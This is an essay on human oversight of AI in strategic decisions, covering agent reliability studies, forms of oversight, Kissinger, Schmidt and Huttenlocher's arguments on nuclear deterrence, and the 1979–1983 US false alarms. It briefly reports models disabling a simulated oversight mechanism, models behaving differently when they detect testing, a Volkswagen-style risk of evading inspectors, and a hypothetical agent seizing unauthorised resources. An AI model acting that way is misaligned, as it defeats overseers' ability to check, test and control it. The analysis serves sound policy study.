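# Human oversight of strategic decisions when AI systems are unpredictable

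## What unpredictability, strategic decisions and human oversight mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which people approve, limit, monitor, stop or later review what an AI system does. Armed forces, banks and government departments now use AI systems in work where mistakes can be very large and hard to undo, and the people who deploy these systems often cannot predict how they will behave. Which decisions must people then keep for themselves, and what would they need in order to do so? Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, were among those who argued that existing arrangements will not be enough.

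The question has become more pressing because AI systems do more by themselves than they did a few years ago. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had linked immature safety practices to a growing number of incidents with agents.

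The reliability of AI models has risen much more slowly than their ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks: general office and web work, and simulated airline customer service. It scored each model on whether it behaved the same way when a task was repeated, whether it coped with small changes in conditions, and whether its stated confidence matched its success. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, while the combined reliability score rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all in the general tasks. Two sets of tasks are a narrow base, as the paper acknowledges, but the gap appeared in models from all three companies tested.

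### Where unpredictability comes from

An AI system is unpredictable when the people who deploy it cannot say in advance what it will do, or how often it will fail, in conditions where nobody has tested it. Unpredictability has at least four sources, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The simplest kind of unpredictability is random variation between runs: a model can succeed at a task and later fail at the same one. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Results still differed, for mundane reasons such as arithmetic rounding and server load. They measure consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because people can plan around it. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores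 only 0.36. All the models scored low, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better.

A system may also fail in conditions unlike its training data. An image classifier that recognises an object in daylight can misread it when the lighting or the background changes. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that "frozen" systems, which stop learning once they are in use, have this weakness too, because the gap is in their training data. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the resulting failures in military systems as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

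An AI system can also pursue its task in a way its users did not anticipate. In one laboratory test that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism along the way. But a surprising strategy can still be sound. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares the strategies that advanced AI may propose with Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War, which succeeded although his subordinate William Sherman thought it unsound. An officer who receives a baffling recommendation must, like Sherman, judge a strategy he does not understand, but he cannot question an AI system as Sherman could question Grant.

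The remaining source of unpredictability is interaction between AI systems. Agents that would each work as intended alone can exhaust a limited resource they share, because each follows its own incentive. Errors also pass from one agent to the next, and agents built on the same underlying model may fail at the same time, so a second AI system is a weaker check on the first than it looks. Bengio and colleagues report that there is still little evidence of such failures outside the laboratory.

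Testing reduces this unpredictability, but a model's behaviour in tests does not always predict its behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues call this difference the "evaluation gap". They cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests barely changed. Some models can now also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each.

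Testing also has a statistical limit. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 1 per cent, and even that bound holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. For comparison, US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. No one can currently give such a figure for a general-purpose AI model.

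### Why opacity is a different problem

An AI system is opaque when people cannot trace why it gave a particular output, even if they can see its inputs and code. Modern AI models store what they learn in neural networks, which are layered structures with billions or trillions of numerical settings. What a model has learned is spread across these settings, so it is hard to isolate the part that produced any one answer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classifies every system built on neural networks as opaque both in practice and in principle.

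Opacity is different from unpredictability, as chess shows. A person playing against a strong chess program cannot consistently predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. But the same person can predict with near certainty that the program will win. A system's result can therefore be quite predictable even when its steps are not.

Conversely, a rule can be transparent and still have effects that nobody foresees, even without AI. Suppose a benefits office stops payment whenever a claimant's form is thirty days late. Any clerk can read the rule and apply it by hand. Then postal workers strike, and the rule cuts off thousands of people who sent their forms on time, which nobody had foreseen.

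*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) treats predictability and understandability as two separate properties of military AI, each with its own threshold. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) goes further and argues that trust does not require transparency. Wood imagines an opaque military system that testers try under a great many conditions and that works every time. He says people would have good grounds to call it reliable, just as they rely on colleagues whose minds they cannot see into.

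That seems right for the conditions the tests cover, but it is much less reassuring outside them. Someone who can follow how a system arrives at its outputs can work out what it would do in a new case. Without that understanding, they have only its record, which doesn't cover conditions that have never occurred. Opacity is therefore different from unpredictability, but it removes one of the main ways of reducing it. Wood accepts part of this, granting that a black box always remains partly unpredictable to its user.

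Reliability is different from predictability. A translation program that always garbles legal contracts is unreliable on contracts but entirely predictable, so its owner can avoid using it for them. A program that garbles one contract in fifty, with no sign of which one, is a bigger problem for overseers.

### What makes a decision strategic

A strategic decision has large consequences that are hard to reverse, and rivals or whole institutions will usually react to it. Ordinary usage is looser. *Strategic Decisions Survey, Taxonomy, and Future Directions from Artificial Intelligence Perspective* (2022) found at least 81 terms under the heading "strategic", with long-term and profound effects as the common feature. Scale is the easiest part of the definition to grasp, but reversibility and the reactions of others matter more.

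Irreversibility matters because committing now gives up the value of waiting. Suppose a project costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 150 or 70, with equal chances. Its average value is 110, so committing today yields an average gain of 10. If the investor can wait until the outcome is known, they gain 50 half the time and walk away without a loss the other half, for an average gain of 25. Committing today is profitable on average, but it yields 15 less than waiting. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory on this point.

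*Metis AI* (2026) applies that theory to AI, with the example of a single keystroke executing a $500 million algorithmic trade. It argues that systems built to maximise expected value will systematically neglect what an irreversible act gives up. This is true of systems that score each action in isolation, but not of those that model their own later choices, because they will count the value of waiting. When a system does score actions in isolation, a human check can restore the pause that the scoring leaves out.

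Rivals' reactions, however, can favour committing early. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024), a mathematical study of competing firms, notes that a costly investment is a credible commitment, which rivals must take into account, and that the threat of a rival moving first can sharply reduce the value of waiting. In the example above, if a rival has more than a 60 per cent chance of seizing the project during the delay, the average gain from waiting falls below 10 and it becomes better to commit now. Much of the pressure to take people out of decisions comes from this risk that a rival will act first, because delay does little harm when no rival is about to act.

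A missile launch meets every part of the definition. A bank-wide trading rule can meet it too, even if each trade is small, because the rule acts on thousands of positions at once, other traders respond within moments, and the bank cannot simply take back completed sales. In a national benefits system, an individual decision may concern a few hundred euros, but if one faulty rule covers a whole population, families fall into debt or lose their homes, and a refund years later does not restore what they lost. Courts, caseworkers and claimants change their behaviour in response. For both the bank and the benefits system, the strategic decision is to adopt the rule, though the people who approved it may have seen it as a technical matter.

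### The forms of oversight and what each requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. Some oversight happens in real time, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Some is slower, as when developers retrain a model because they notice its performance has drifted over many patients, or because a compliance officer compels them to.

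*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer must have: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to foresee a risk and know what would avert it, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks the first, as does one whose objections the organisation routinely ignores. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options".

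The forms below run from control over single actions to the choice of whether to use a system at all.

| Form of oversight | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action (human in the loop) | Enough to examine every case before the moment to act passes | The evidence behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation | Power to refuse, without penalty for refusing |
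| Supervision with power to stop (human on the loop) | An interval between the first sign of trouble and the harm | A live view of what the system is doing, and knowledge of what is normal | Power to halt the system at once, through a control that works |
| Preset limits | Mostly before deployment | A forecast of which actions could do serious harm | Power to fix limits that neither the system nor a hurried operator can lift |
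| Outside audit | Days to months, often after the event | Logs, test results and access to the system itself | Independence from the operator, and power to compel disclosure and changes |
| Refusal to deploy | Before deployment | Evidence of how often and how badly the system fails in realistic use | Power to say no to those who expect to gain from the system |

Having a person approve each action may be the safest form of oversight when there are few decisions. It suits decision-support systems (software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides). Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise fails unpredictably can be useful as an assistant, because someone reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. A high volume of decisions leaves little time for review, though. An official who must approve 1,000 recommendations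 in an eight-hour day has under thirty seconds for each.

Supervision avoids that burden, since the system acts by itself and the person steps in only when something goes wrong, but it requires sustained attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

Both forms are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Users of a system that is nearly always right get little practice in spotting its errors. People also override correct outputs, so how often an overseer intervenes is a poor measure of whether the oversight works. An organisation that makes someone responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real ability to do it creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control.

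Preset limits work without anyone's attention at the critical moment. A bank can cap the size of any position its software may take, and an engineer can withhold the password that an agent would need to delete a database. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of, so it offers little protection against solutions nobody anticipated. Limits on what the system can reach are more reliable, because they hold whatever method the system uses.

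Outside audit comes too late for a single irreversible act. It is better suited to decisions that a system repeats, where an auditor who finds a fault in the first month can protect people in later months. Refusal to deploy is the only form of oversight that does not depend on someone noticing a failure in time. However, it gives up everything the system would have done well, and one party's refusal does not stop its competitors from deploying.

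### Restraint between rivals

States have their own terms for this last difficulty, most of which come from the study of nuclear weapons. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the adversary expect to lose more than it would gain. It therefore depends on each side having some idea of how the other would respond.

In arms control, rivals limit their weapons or how they use them, by agreement or tacitly, to make war less likely or less destructive. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, for instance by sending inspectors to count missiles at a base.

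A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline between capitals or advance notice of a missile test, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting weapons. UNIDIR (2020) includes such measures for military decision-support systems that use AI. Borrie (2023), in *Strategic Technologies*, urges nuclear-armed states to clarify or restrict how they behave with new strategic capabilities, and to "lengthen the fuze" when a crisis escalates, which means allowing more decision time. Decision time is the interval between a warning or recommendation and the moment by which someone must act on it.

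## The case made by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher

Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also make longer decision time a central demand of their 2021 book, *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future*. They argue that AI reaches results people can neither explain nor foresee, and that people must therefore keep control of irreversible military decisions.

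Kissinger came to AI in his nineties and by accident. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he recalled trying to avoid a lecture on the subject until Schmidt, at the door, urged him to go back in. In 2018 he published an essay, "How the Enlightenment Ends", about machines whose decisions people could not understand. A year later he wrote *The Metamorphosis* with Schmidt and Huttenlocher for The Atlantic, and their book grew out of their regular conversations. Kissinger died in November 2023, and his last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft, came out a year later.

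### The argument in steps

Much the same argument runs through all these works. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI reaches useful results whose grounds nobody can state.
2. AI is "imprecise, dynamic, emergent and capable of learning", as Schmidt told Newsweek, so people cannot be sure what it will do.
3. AI is entering armies, markets and governments faster than these institutions can adapt.
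4. Nuclear deterrence assumed that each side could estimate the other's capabilities and count on a rational response, and AI weakens both assumptions.
5. Some actions, above all the use of nuclear weapons, are irreversible.
6. People must therefore keep the final decision on such actions, and enough time to make it.

The authors' favourite example of an unexplained result is AlphaZero, a chess program from Google's DeepMind. Its developers gave it the rules and had it play against itself. *Our AI Odyssey*, Joseph Nye's (2021) review of the book, recounts that after four hours of self-play it beat Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, winning 28 games and drawing 72. Some of its moves looked counterintuitive or wrong to experts. *The Metamorphosis* adds the everyday example of driverless cars, some of which inch forward at traffic lights as impatient drivers do, although they have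 no rule for doing so.

The other main example is halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers discovered in 2020 by having AI search through millions of compounds. Kissinger concluded that the scientists knew the drug worked but not why. This overstates the mystery, because the same researchers tested halicin on bacteria and in mice and found evidence that it kills by disrupting the chemical gradient across the cell membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy. It is still hard to trace why the model picked this compound out of so many, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug would care much more about its record in trials.

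Schmidt's four adjectives for AI mix two problems, opacity and unpredictability. "Imprecise" describes opacity, since he meant that AI, like a teenager, cannot explain why it did something. He explained "dynamic and emergent" as constant change, and he called learning the most important feature. These features make AI unpredictable, though not every system has them, since many models stop learning once they are in use. Kissinger gave a reason for unpredictability that applies more widely. Even if people and a machine share a goal, he said, the machine may interpret the best means slightly differently, and after five years the results may be very far from what people wanted. Schmidt's example was a computer that correctly calculates that winning a war requires letting an aircraft carrier sink with 5,000 people aboard.

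Kissinger compared the slow institutional response to AI with the earlier response to nuclear weapons. Participants in seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech had developed ideas that governments later used in arms control, and in 2021 he saw nothing similar for AI, either within the United States or between it and China. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (November 2025), Schmidt thought the problem had grown more urgent, citing models that reason step by step, agents that carry out their own plans, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He imagined a business owner who leaves an agent running overnight to improve a supply chain and finds by dawn that it has taken far more of the company's resources than anyone authorised. Yet when Newsweek asked him, around the time of the 2021 book, whether popular fears of an AI takeover had any basis in reality, he said no.

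The claim about deterrence owes the most to Kissinger's own career. Missiles and bombers were large enough to count, so the superpowers could sign agreements and verify them. *The Metamorphosis* predicts that AI will give states a reason to hide their capabilities. If one side's software discovers a new tactic in simulation, the tactic is valuable only while the rival doesn't know about it, so disclosing it in negotiations would give up the advantage. In passages quoted by Gizmodo, the book adds that an AI pilot may not respond to the signals and feints that work on people, and that even the country that owns an AI weapon may not know exactly how powerful it is. A government would then be unsure of its own forces as well as its rival's. A review in E-International Relations identifies questions this leaves open, such as how far a state could fall behind before the gap mattered in a crisis.

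Cold War governments had large gaps in their knowledge too. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. Ignorance of a rival's AI also does not always make war more likely. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that intelligence gaps about an adversary's algorithms raised the likelihood of escalation only once the two states were already fighting below the nuclear threshold. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's claim is therefore better supported for a war that has begun than for deterrence in peacetime.

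### What the book proposes

Gardels's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* quotes the book's recommendations to governments at length. The first is that leaders of rival powers should talk regularly, starting before a crisis, so that each side knows in general terms what the other is doing. Kissinger recognized that a government that warns its adversary about a threat may teach the adversary something it had not yet developed. Discussing only general risks avoids most of this danger but leaves each side ignorant of the details.

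Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also want the leading AI powers to compare their doctrines, meaning when and how they would use these capabilities, and look for points of agreement. They want competition to continue within limits that each side can verify, but verification would be difficult. Nye observes that nuclear weapons are large and countable, while swarms of drones are harder to verify and the algorithms that guide them harder still. Lin (2025) thinks states are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear weapons, because even highly intrusive inspections would leave daunting problems. A declared doctrine is useful even without inspections because rivals can learn from it what to avoid, though the government that declared it can abandon it at any time.

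Nuclear-armed states should review their fail-safes, the devices and procedures that prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch, and extend them to cover cyberattacks on command systems and early-warning sensors. This is the most achievable item on the list because each state can do it alone and has its own reasons to. Lin thinks a country can also act alone to limit the risks of AI, by keeping to uses where the stakes are low, people have time to review the output, and operators can isolate the system if it fails.

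Longer decision time is the measure closest to the argument's conclusion. The book proposes that the major powers agree on ways to maximise it when tension is high, so that people have time to think before making irrevocable decisions. Schmidt's chief worry at the 2021 lecture was launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide in this situation, but days or weeks in others.

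A rule about AI would do little to lengthen those minutes, because the flight time of the incoming missiles sets the limit. A leader can risk waiting only if enough weapons would survive the attack to retaliate, and the weapons most likely to survive are hidden submarines and mobile launchers. Schmidt warned in 2026 that this assurance disappears as AI gets better at finding them. AI could therefore shorten the time leaders have to decide, even if it takes no part in the launch decision.

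The last international measure is a campaign, backed by diplomacy and the threat of force, to stop military AI from spreading to those who would use it for "unacceptably destructive purposes". Nuclear non-proliferation relied on controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, which few countries could make. Schmidt conceded in 2025 that no equivalent mechanism exists for AI, and open-weight models make one harder to design. Newcomers also have a reason to resist the proposal, because it restrains them while leaving the leading powers free to continue developing military AI.

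The authors want a national commission of respected figures from government, business and universities, which Kissinger had already called for in 2018. Nye describes its two tasks as keeping the country competitive in AI and raising awareness of AI's effects on culture. These tasks could conflict, because a commission worried about falling behind is unlikely to recommend delay. At the 2021 lecture, Kissinger also said he wanted companies to accompany their AI discoveries with studies of the implications. He did not explain who would act if a study reached an alarming conclusion.

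The book also proposes professional certification, compliance monitoring and audits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Marc Rotenberg doubts that licensing would work. He suggests that a sophisticated AI system could evade inspectors, as Volkswagen did by designing cars to comply with emissions rules only during tests. This concern is less speculative than it was in 2021, because some models can now detect when they are being tested.

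*Genesis* is more ambitious. According to Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, it describes a supranational body that would license AI production facilities and regulate their operation, and a protocol under which the United States and China would jointly manage AI's dangers. Reiss asks how such a body would punish violators, and why other states would accept being permanently subordinate to the two powers. Its authors called the effort required Herculean. They still took the nuclear age as their model, as did Kissinger and Allison in *The Path to AI Arms Control* and a 2025 proposal on deterrence that Schmidt co-wrote.

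### Which premise does the work

Opacity, unpredictability, speed and irreversibility contribute unequally to the argument. One way to compare them is to remove each in turn and see whether the conclusion still follows.

A system's opacity is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that humans must oversee its decisions. Suppose a government installs a short program that launches missiles whenever two radar stations report an attack. Anyone can read the rule, but leaving the launch to it would still be reckless because both stations could be wrong. The model's choice of halicin was opaque, but nobody had to approve each step of its search because the researchers had time to test the drug before anyone took it.

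If the system's actions could be reversed, people could let it make mistakes and correct them later. If it were predictable, officials could make the decision in advance, because they would know exactly what they were choosing when they switched it on. Some people would still object on moral grounds that a machine should never take a life, but that objection does not depend on the machine being unpredictable. Speed makes it harder for people to decide and tempts governments to leave them out, but it is not a reason why people should decide.

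Let p be the chance that a system's recommendation is wrong, d the share of wrong recommendations that a human reviewer catches, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Review then prevents an average loss of p × d × L per decision. Let C be the average loss that review causes per decision, including losses from delay and from blocking correct recommendations. Human review is worth having when p × d × L is greater than C.

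Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, each error causes a loss of 10,000 units, and a reviewer catches half of the errors. Review then prevents an average loss of 5 units per decision, so it is worthwhile if it costs 2. If people could reverse most of the damage, reducing the loss from each error to 1,000 units, review would prevent an average loss of only 0.5 units and would not be worth its cost. It would also not be worth its cost if the loss stayed at 10,000 units but the reviewer was rushed and caught only one error in ten, because it would then prevent an average loss of 1 unit.

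This supports Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's demand for both a human reviewer and time to review, because a hurried reviewer adds delay but little safety. Opacity lowers d, because a reviewer who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation will catch fewer errors. Unpredictability means that nobody knows p, so assuming it is negligible is unwise when the possible loss is enormous.

Schmidt's latest account of nuclear risk fits this reading, because the machine he fears could be entirely transparent. In *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, an interview with Gardels published in 2026, he described a machine that "functions exactly as designed, with bad data" and acts too fast for anyone to stop it.

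### People are opaque too

Schmidt's comparison with a teenager raises the question of why opacity should disqualify machines if people cannot explain themselves either. Voters cannot see into a president's mind, and a large ministry may be unable to reconstruct why it took a decision ten years ago. Human control also concentrates power in fallible hands. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that in China one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) granted that AI might bring a new objectivity to strategic decisions because it is immune to fear and favour, but they still thought human subjectivity essential to the responsible use of force.

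The objection defeats any argument that relies on opacity alone. It is less effective against the argument from unpredictability, because people are unpredictable in more familiar ways. Governments have long experience of how officers behave under pressure, and they have designed second signatures, courts martial and chains of command based on that experience. A superior can question an officer, and the officer wants to survive the war. People also act slowly enough for others to intervene, whereas many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once.

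Some of these advantages disappear when decisions are rushed. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that technologies that shorten the time for decisions may run into the limits of human thinking and organisation. The best case for human control is therefore a case for having both a human and a machine check, since the two tend to fail in different ways, and allowing either to prevent a launch. The rule proposed by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher is narrower, because it would stop an AI system from starting a nuclear war but would not restrain a leader who wanted to start one.

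### Board games and real wars

AlphaZero had advantages that a general lacks: fixed rules, a full view of the board, a clear definition of winning and as many practice games as its developers wanted to run. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) raises the related question of whether the economic setting that produced systems such as ChatGPT affects how viable AI can be in war.

This is a good objection to the idea that AI will discover brilliant strategies beyond human understanding. It does not weaken the case for oversight, because a system that excels in simulation but performs unevenly in battle is harder to predict than one that excels in both. The choice of examples may still do harm, since an officer who has read mainly about AlphaZero's triumphs may mistake a bad recommendation for a brilliant one. Schmidt still tells such stories. An interview transcribed in Coconote's *Eric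 Schmidt's Insights on AI Development* starts with a move that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, invented in the game of Go. But his 2025 essay relies on language models and agents, so the argument no longer depends on games.

It is also unclear whether any government wants to hand nuclear decisions to AI. AI Frontiers argues that armed forces adopt AI to save money, time and staff, and feel little pressure to make those savings in nuclear warfighting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* considers the possibility that the risks of AI will make decision-makers more cautious about where they use it. If governments don't want to delegate nuclear decisions, they would give up very little by requiring human control of launches, which is a reason to adopt such a rule. But the rule would not stop AI from shaping the intelligence and warnings that reach the person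 who decides.

### What "human control" means

The book's vagueness about control is a more serious weakness. It says that defences will have to be automated "without ceding the essential element of human control". That could mean anything from a person approving every shot to an official setting limits months in advance. Nye, who admired the book, wished it said more about how people can control AI. Sutherlin (2023), reviewing it for the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, responded to its call for limits by asking "How?" Glenn (2023), writing for the US Army War College, was kinder. He found little that would be new to experts but thought the implications for national security were worth considering.

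Other passages in the book weaken the case for human control. Once AI performs better than people at a task, the authors write, failing to use it may come to look "decadent, perverse, or even negligent". Nye wonders whether doctors who override a machine's reading of a mammogram could face malpractice suits. An officer who overrules a targeting system with a better record than his own faces a similar risk. He has the formal power to refuse, but if he is wrong, the decision may end his career.

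The principle is most defensible when limited to actions that are both irreversible and strategic. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's proposals focus on giving people time to consider such actions, but time is of little use to someone who sees only the machine's summary or expects to be fired for saying no.

### Schmidt's interests

Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman, scholars of technology and its politics, reviewed the book for The American Prospect (2021) and judged it part of a public relations campaign for large technology companies. Schmidt used to run Google, and the reviewers note that most of the book's examples came from Google, its parent company or firms it had bought. He had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended $40 billion in federal investment in AI. His stake in the subject has since grown. He disclosed in his 2025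 essay that he had invested in the AI company Anthropic. He has also founded companies that develop battlefield drones used in Ukraine's defence.

These interests are a reason for caution about claims that rest on Schmidt's own word, such as his statement that drones flown by trained operators caused minimal collateral damage in the engagements he has seen. They do not make any premise false, and nuclear war is irreversible regardless of Schmidt's interests.

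Whittaker and Suchman's complaint about inevitability is stronger. *The Metamorphosis* calls the AI revolution unstoppable, and the book warns that attempts to halt it would cede the future to bolder people. Both works thus discourage refusing to deploy AI. Competition between states is a real argument against one country giving up AI altogether, but it does not show that a particular ministry needs a particular system. A government can decline one application while pursuing others.

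### Schmidt's position in 2026

In the 2026 interview Schmidt said he expects conventional weapons to have "humans on the loop", who would not necessarily authorise each shot. He based this on the war in Ukraine, where he said Ukrainian drone units caused 96 per cent of Russian casualties in March 2026. He added that drone operators are now the most valuable targets on the battlefield, so armies want to move them away from it. He regards the move to humans on the loop as a new form of the delegation that has always existed in a chain of command. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because a mistake could end civilisation and the case for speed is weakest. He said a small number of people must be able to question a system's output before nuclear weapons are used.

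This is consistent with the book's narrowest rule, which kept AI from "irretrievable actions with strategic consequences" but accepted that defences would be automated. A single drone strike cannot be undone, but it seldom has strategic consequences. However, the book also said that in a crisis people must bear final responsibility for whether "advanced weapons" are deployed, a term that covers much more than nuclear missiles. In 2021 Schmidt named automatic weapons systems as a case where people might not feel in control. Nye wrote that year that the United States distinguished weapons under human control from weapons that make lethal decisions without an operator, and said it would not possess the second kind. A drone that fires without anyone approving the shot comes close to that description, even if a supervisor is watching. Schmidt has kept the original claim for nuclear weapons but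 relaxed it for most other military activity.

Drawing a line between conventional and nuclear weapons is problematic because conventional attacks can have nuclear consequences. Suppose a swarm of drones destroys a radar station that also watches for incoming missiles. The country that loses it may conclude that a nuclear strike is about to follow. To prevent this, a supervisor watching hundreds of drones would have to notice one unusual target in the seconds before impact. CSIS adds to the concern by placing the danger from unknown algorithms in conventional fighting between nuclear powers, where Schmidt would loosen control.

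His comparison with the chain of command is limited because a commander expects a captain to stop and ask when a target looks wrong, and nobody can yet be sure that a drone would do the same. Supervision of conventional weapons would therefore also need preset limits, such as a ban on striking any target connected to a rival's nuclear forces. Neither the software nor its supervisor could lift that ban during a battle.

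## Nuclear false alarms from 1979 to 1983

People oversaw machines in decisions about nuclear war long before modern AI. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported missile attacks several times. The computers ran ordinary programs that engineers could read, but nobody had predicted how they would fail, and the officers on duty had only minutes to decide whether to believe the warnings.

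### How American officers checked a warning

The American warning system used infrared satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars to track the missile itself. The Senate investigation report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes this reliance on two different physical effects as fundamental to the design, because officers could check one against the other.

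The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts. The most important were the Pentagon's command centre and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to all four posts, so officers at the other three could compare NORAD's analysis with the original readings.

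When a signal looked suspicious, duty officers at the posts began with a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only a missile attack conference would include the president, and by October 1980 nobody had ever called one. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 display conferences about harmless events or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America.

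William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined a threat assessment conference at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. One of three radars on the west coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The duty officer considered alerting the defence secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. He added that he could have put the president on the line at once, but only with data too uncertain to support a decision.

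### The test data of November 1979

Five weeks later, on 9 November, the displays showed a mass attack. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to Carter a report from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, that NORAD's display showed over 200 missiles coming from submarines. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the total on the screens at 1,400.

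The missiles belonged to a test scenario that had entered the live system. Because the scenario was written to resemble an attack, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. According to Brown, a threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes.

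In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown, however, told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's report is probably the better evidence, since he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the records, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

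According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software on its live computers, and its commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers had reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examined federal spending for Congress.

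### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty controller still sent the alert crews to their bombers to start the engines, so that the bombers could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, and then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Shortly afterwards, the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines.

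Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the conference procedure, an airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that no attack was coming.

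On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. Bomber crews started their engines again. GAO lists this alarm among those that led to a threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that afternoon, records that officers kept it from reaching that level.

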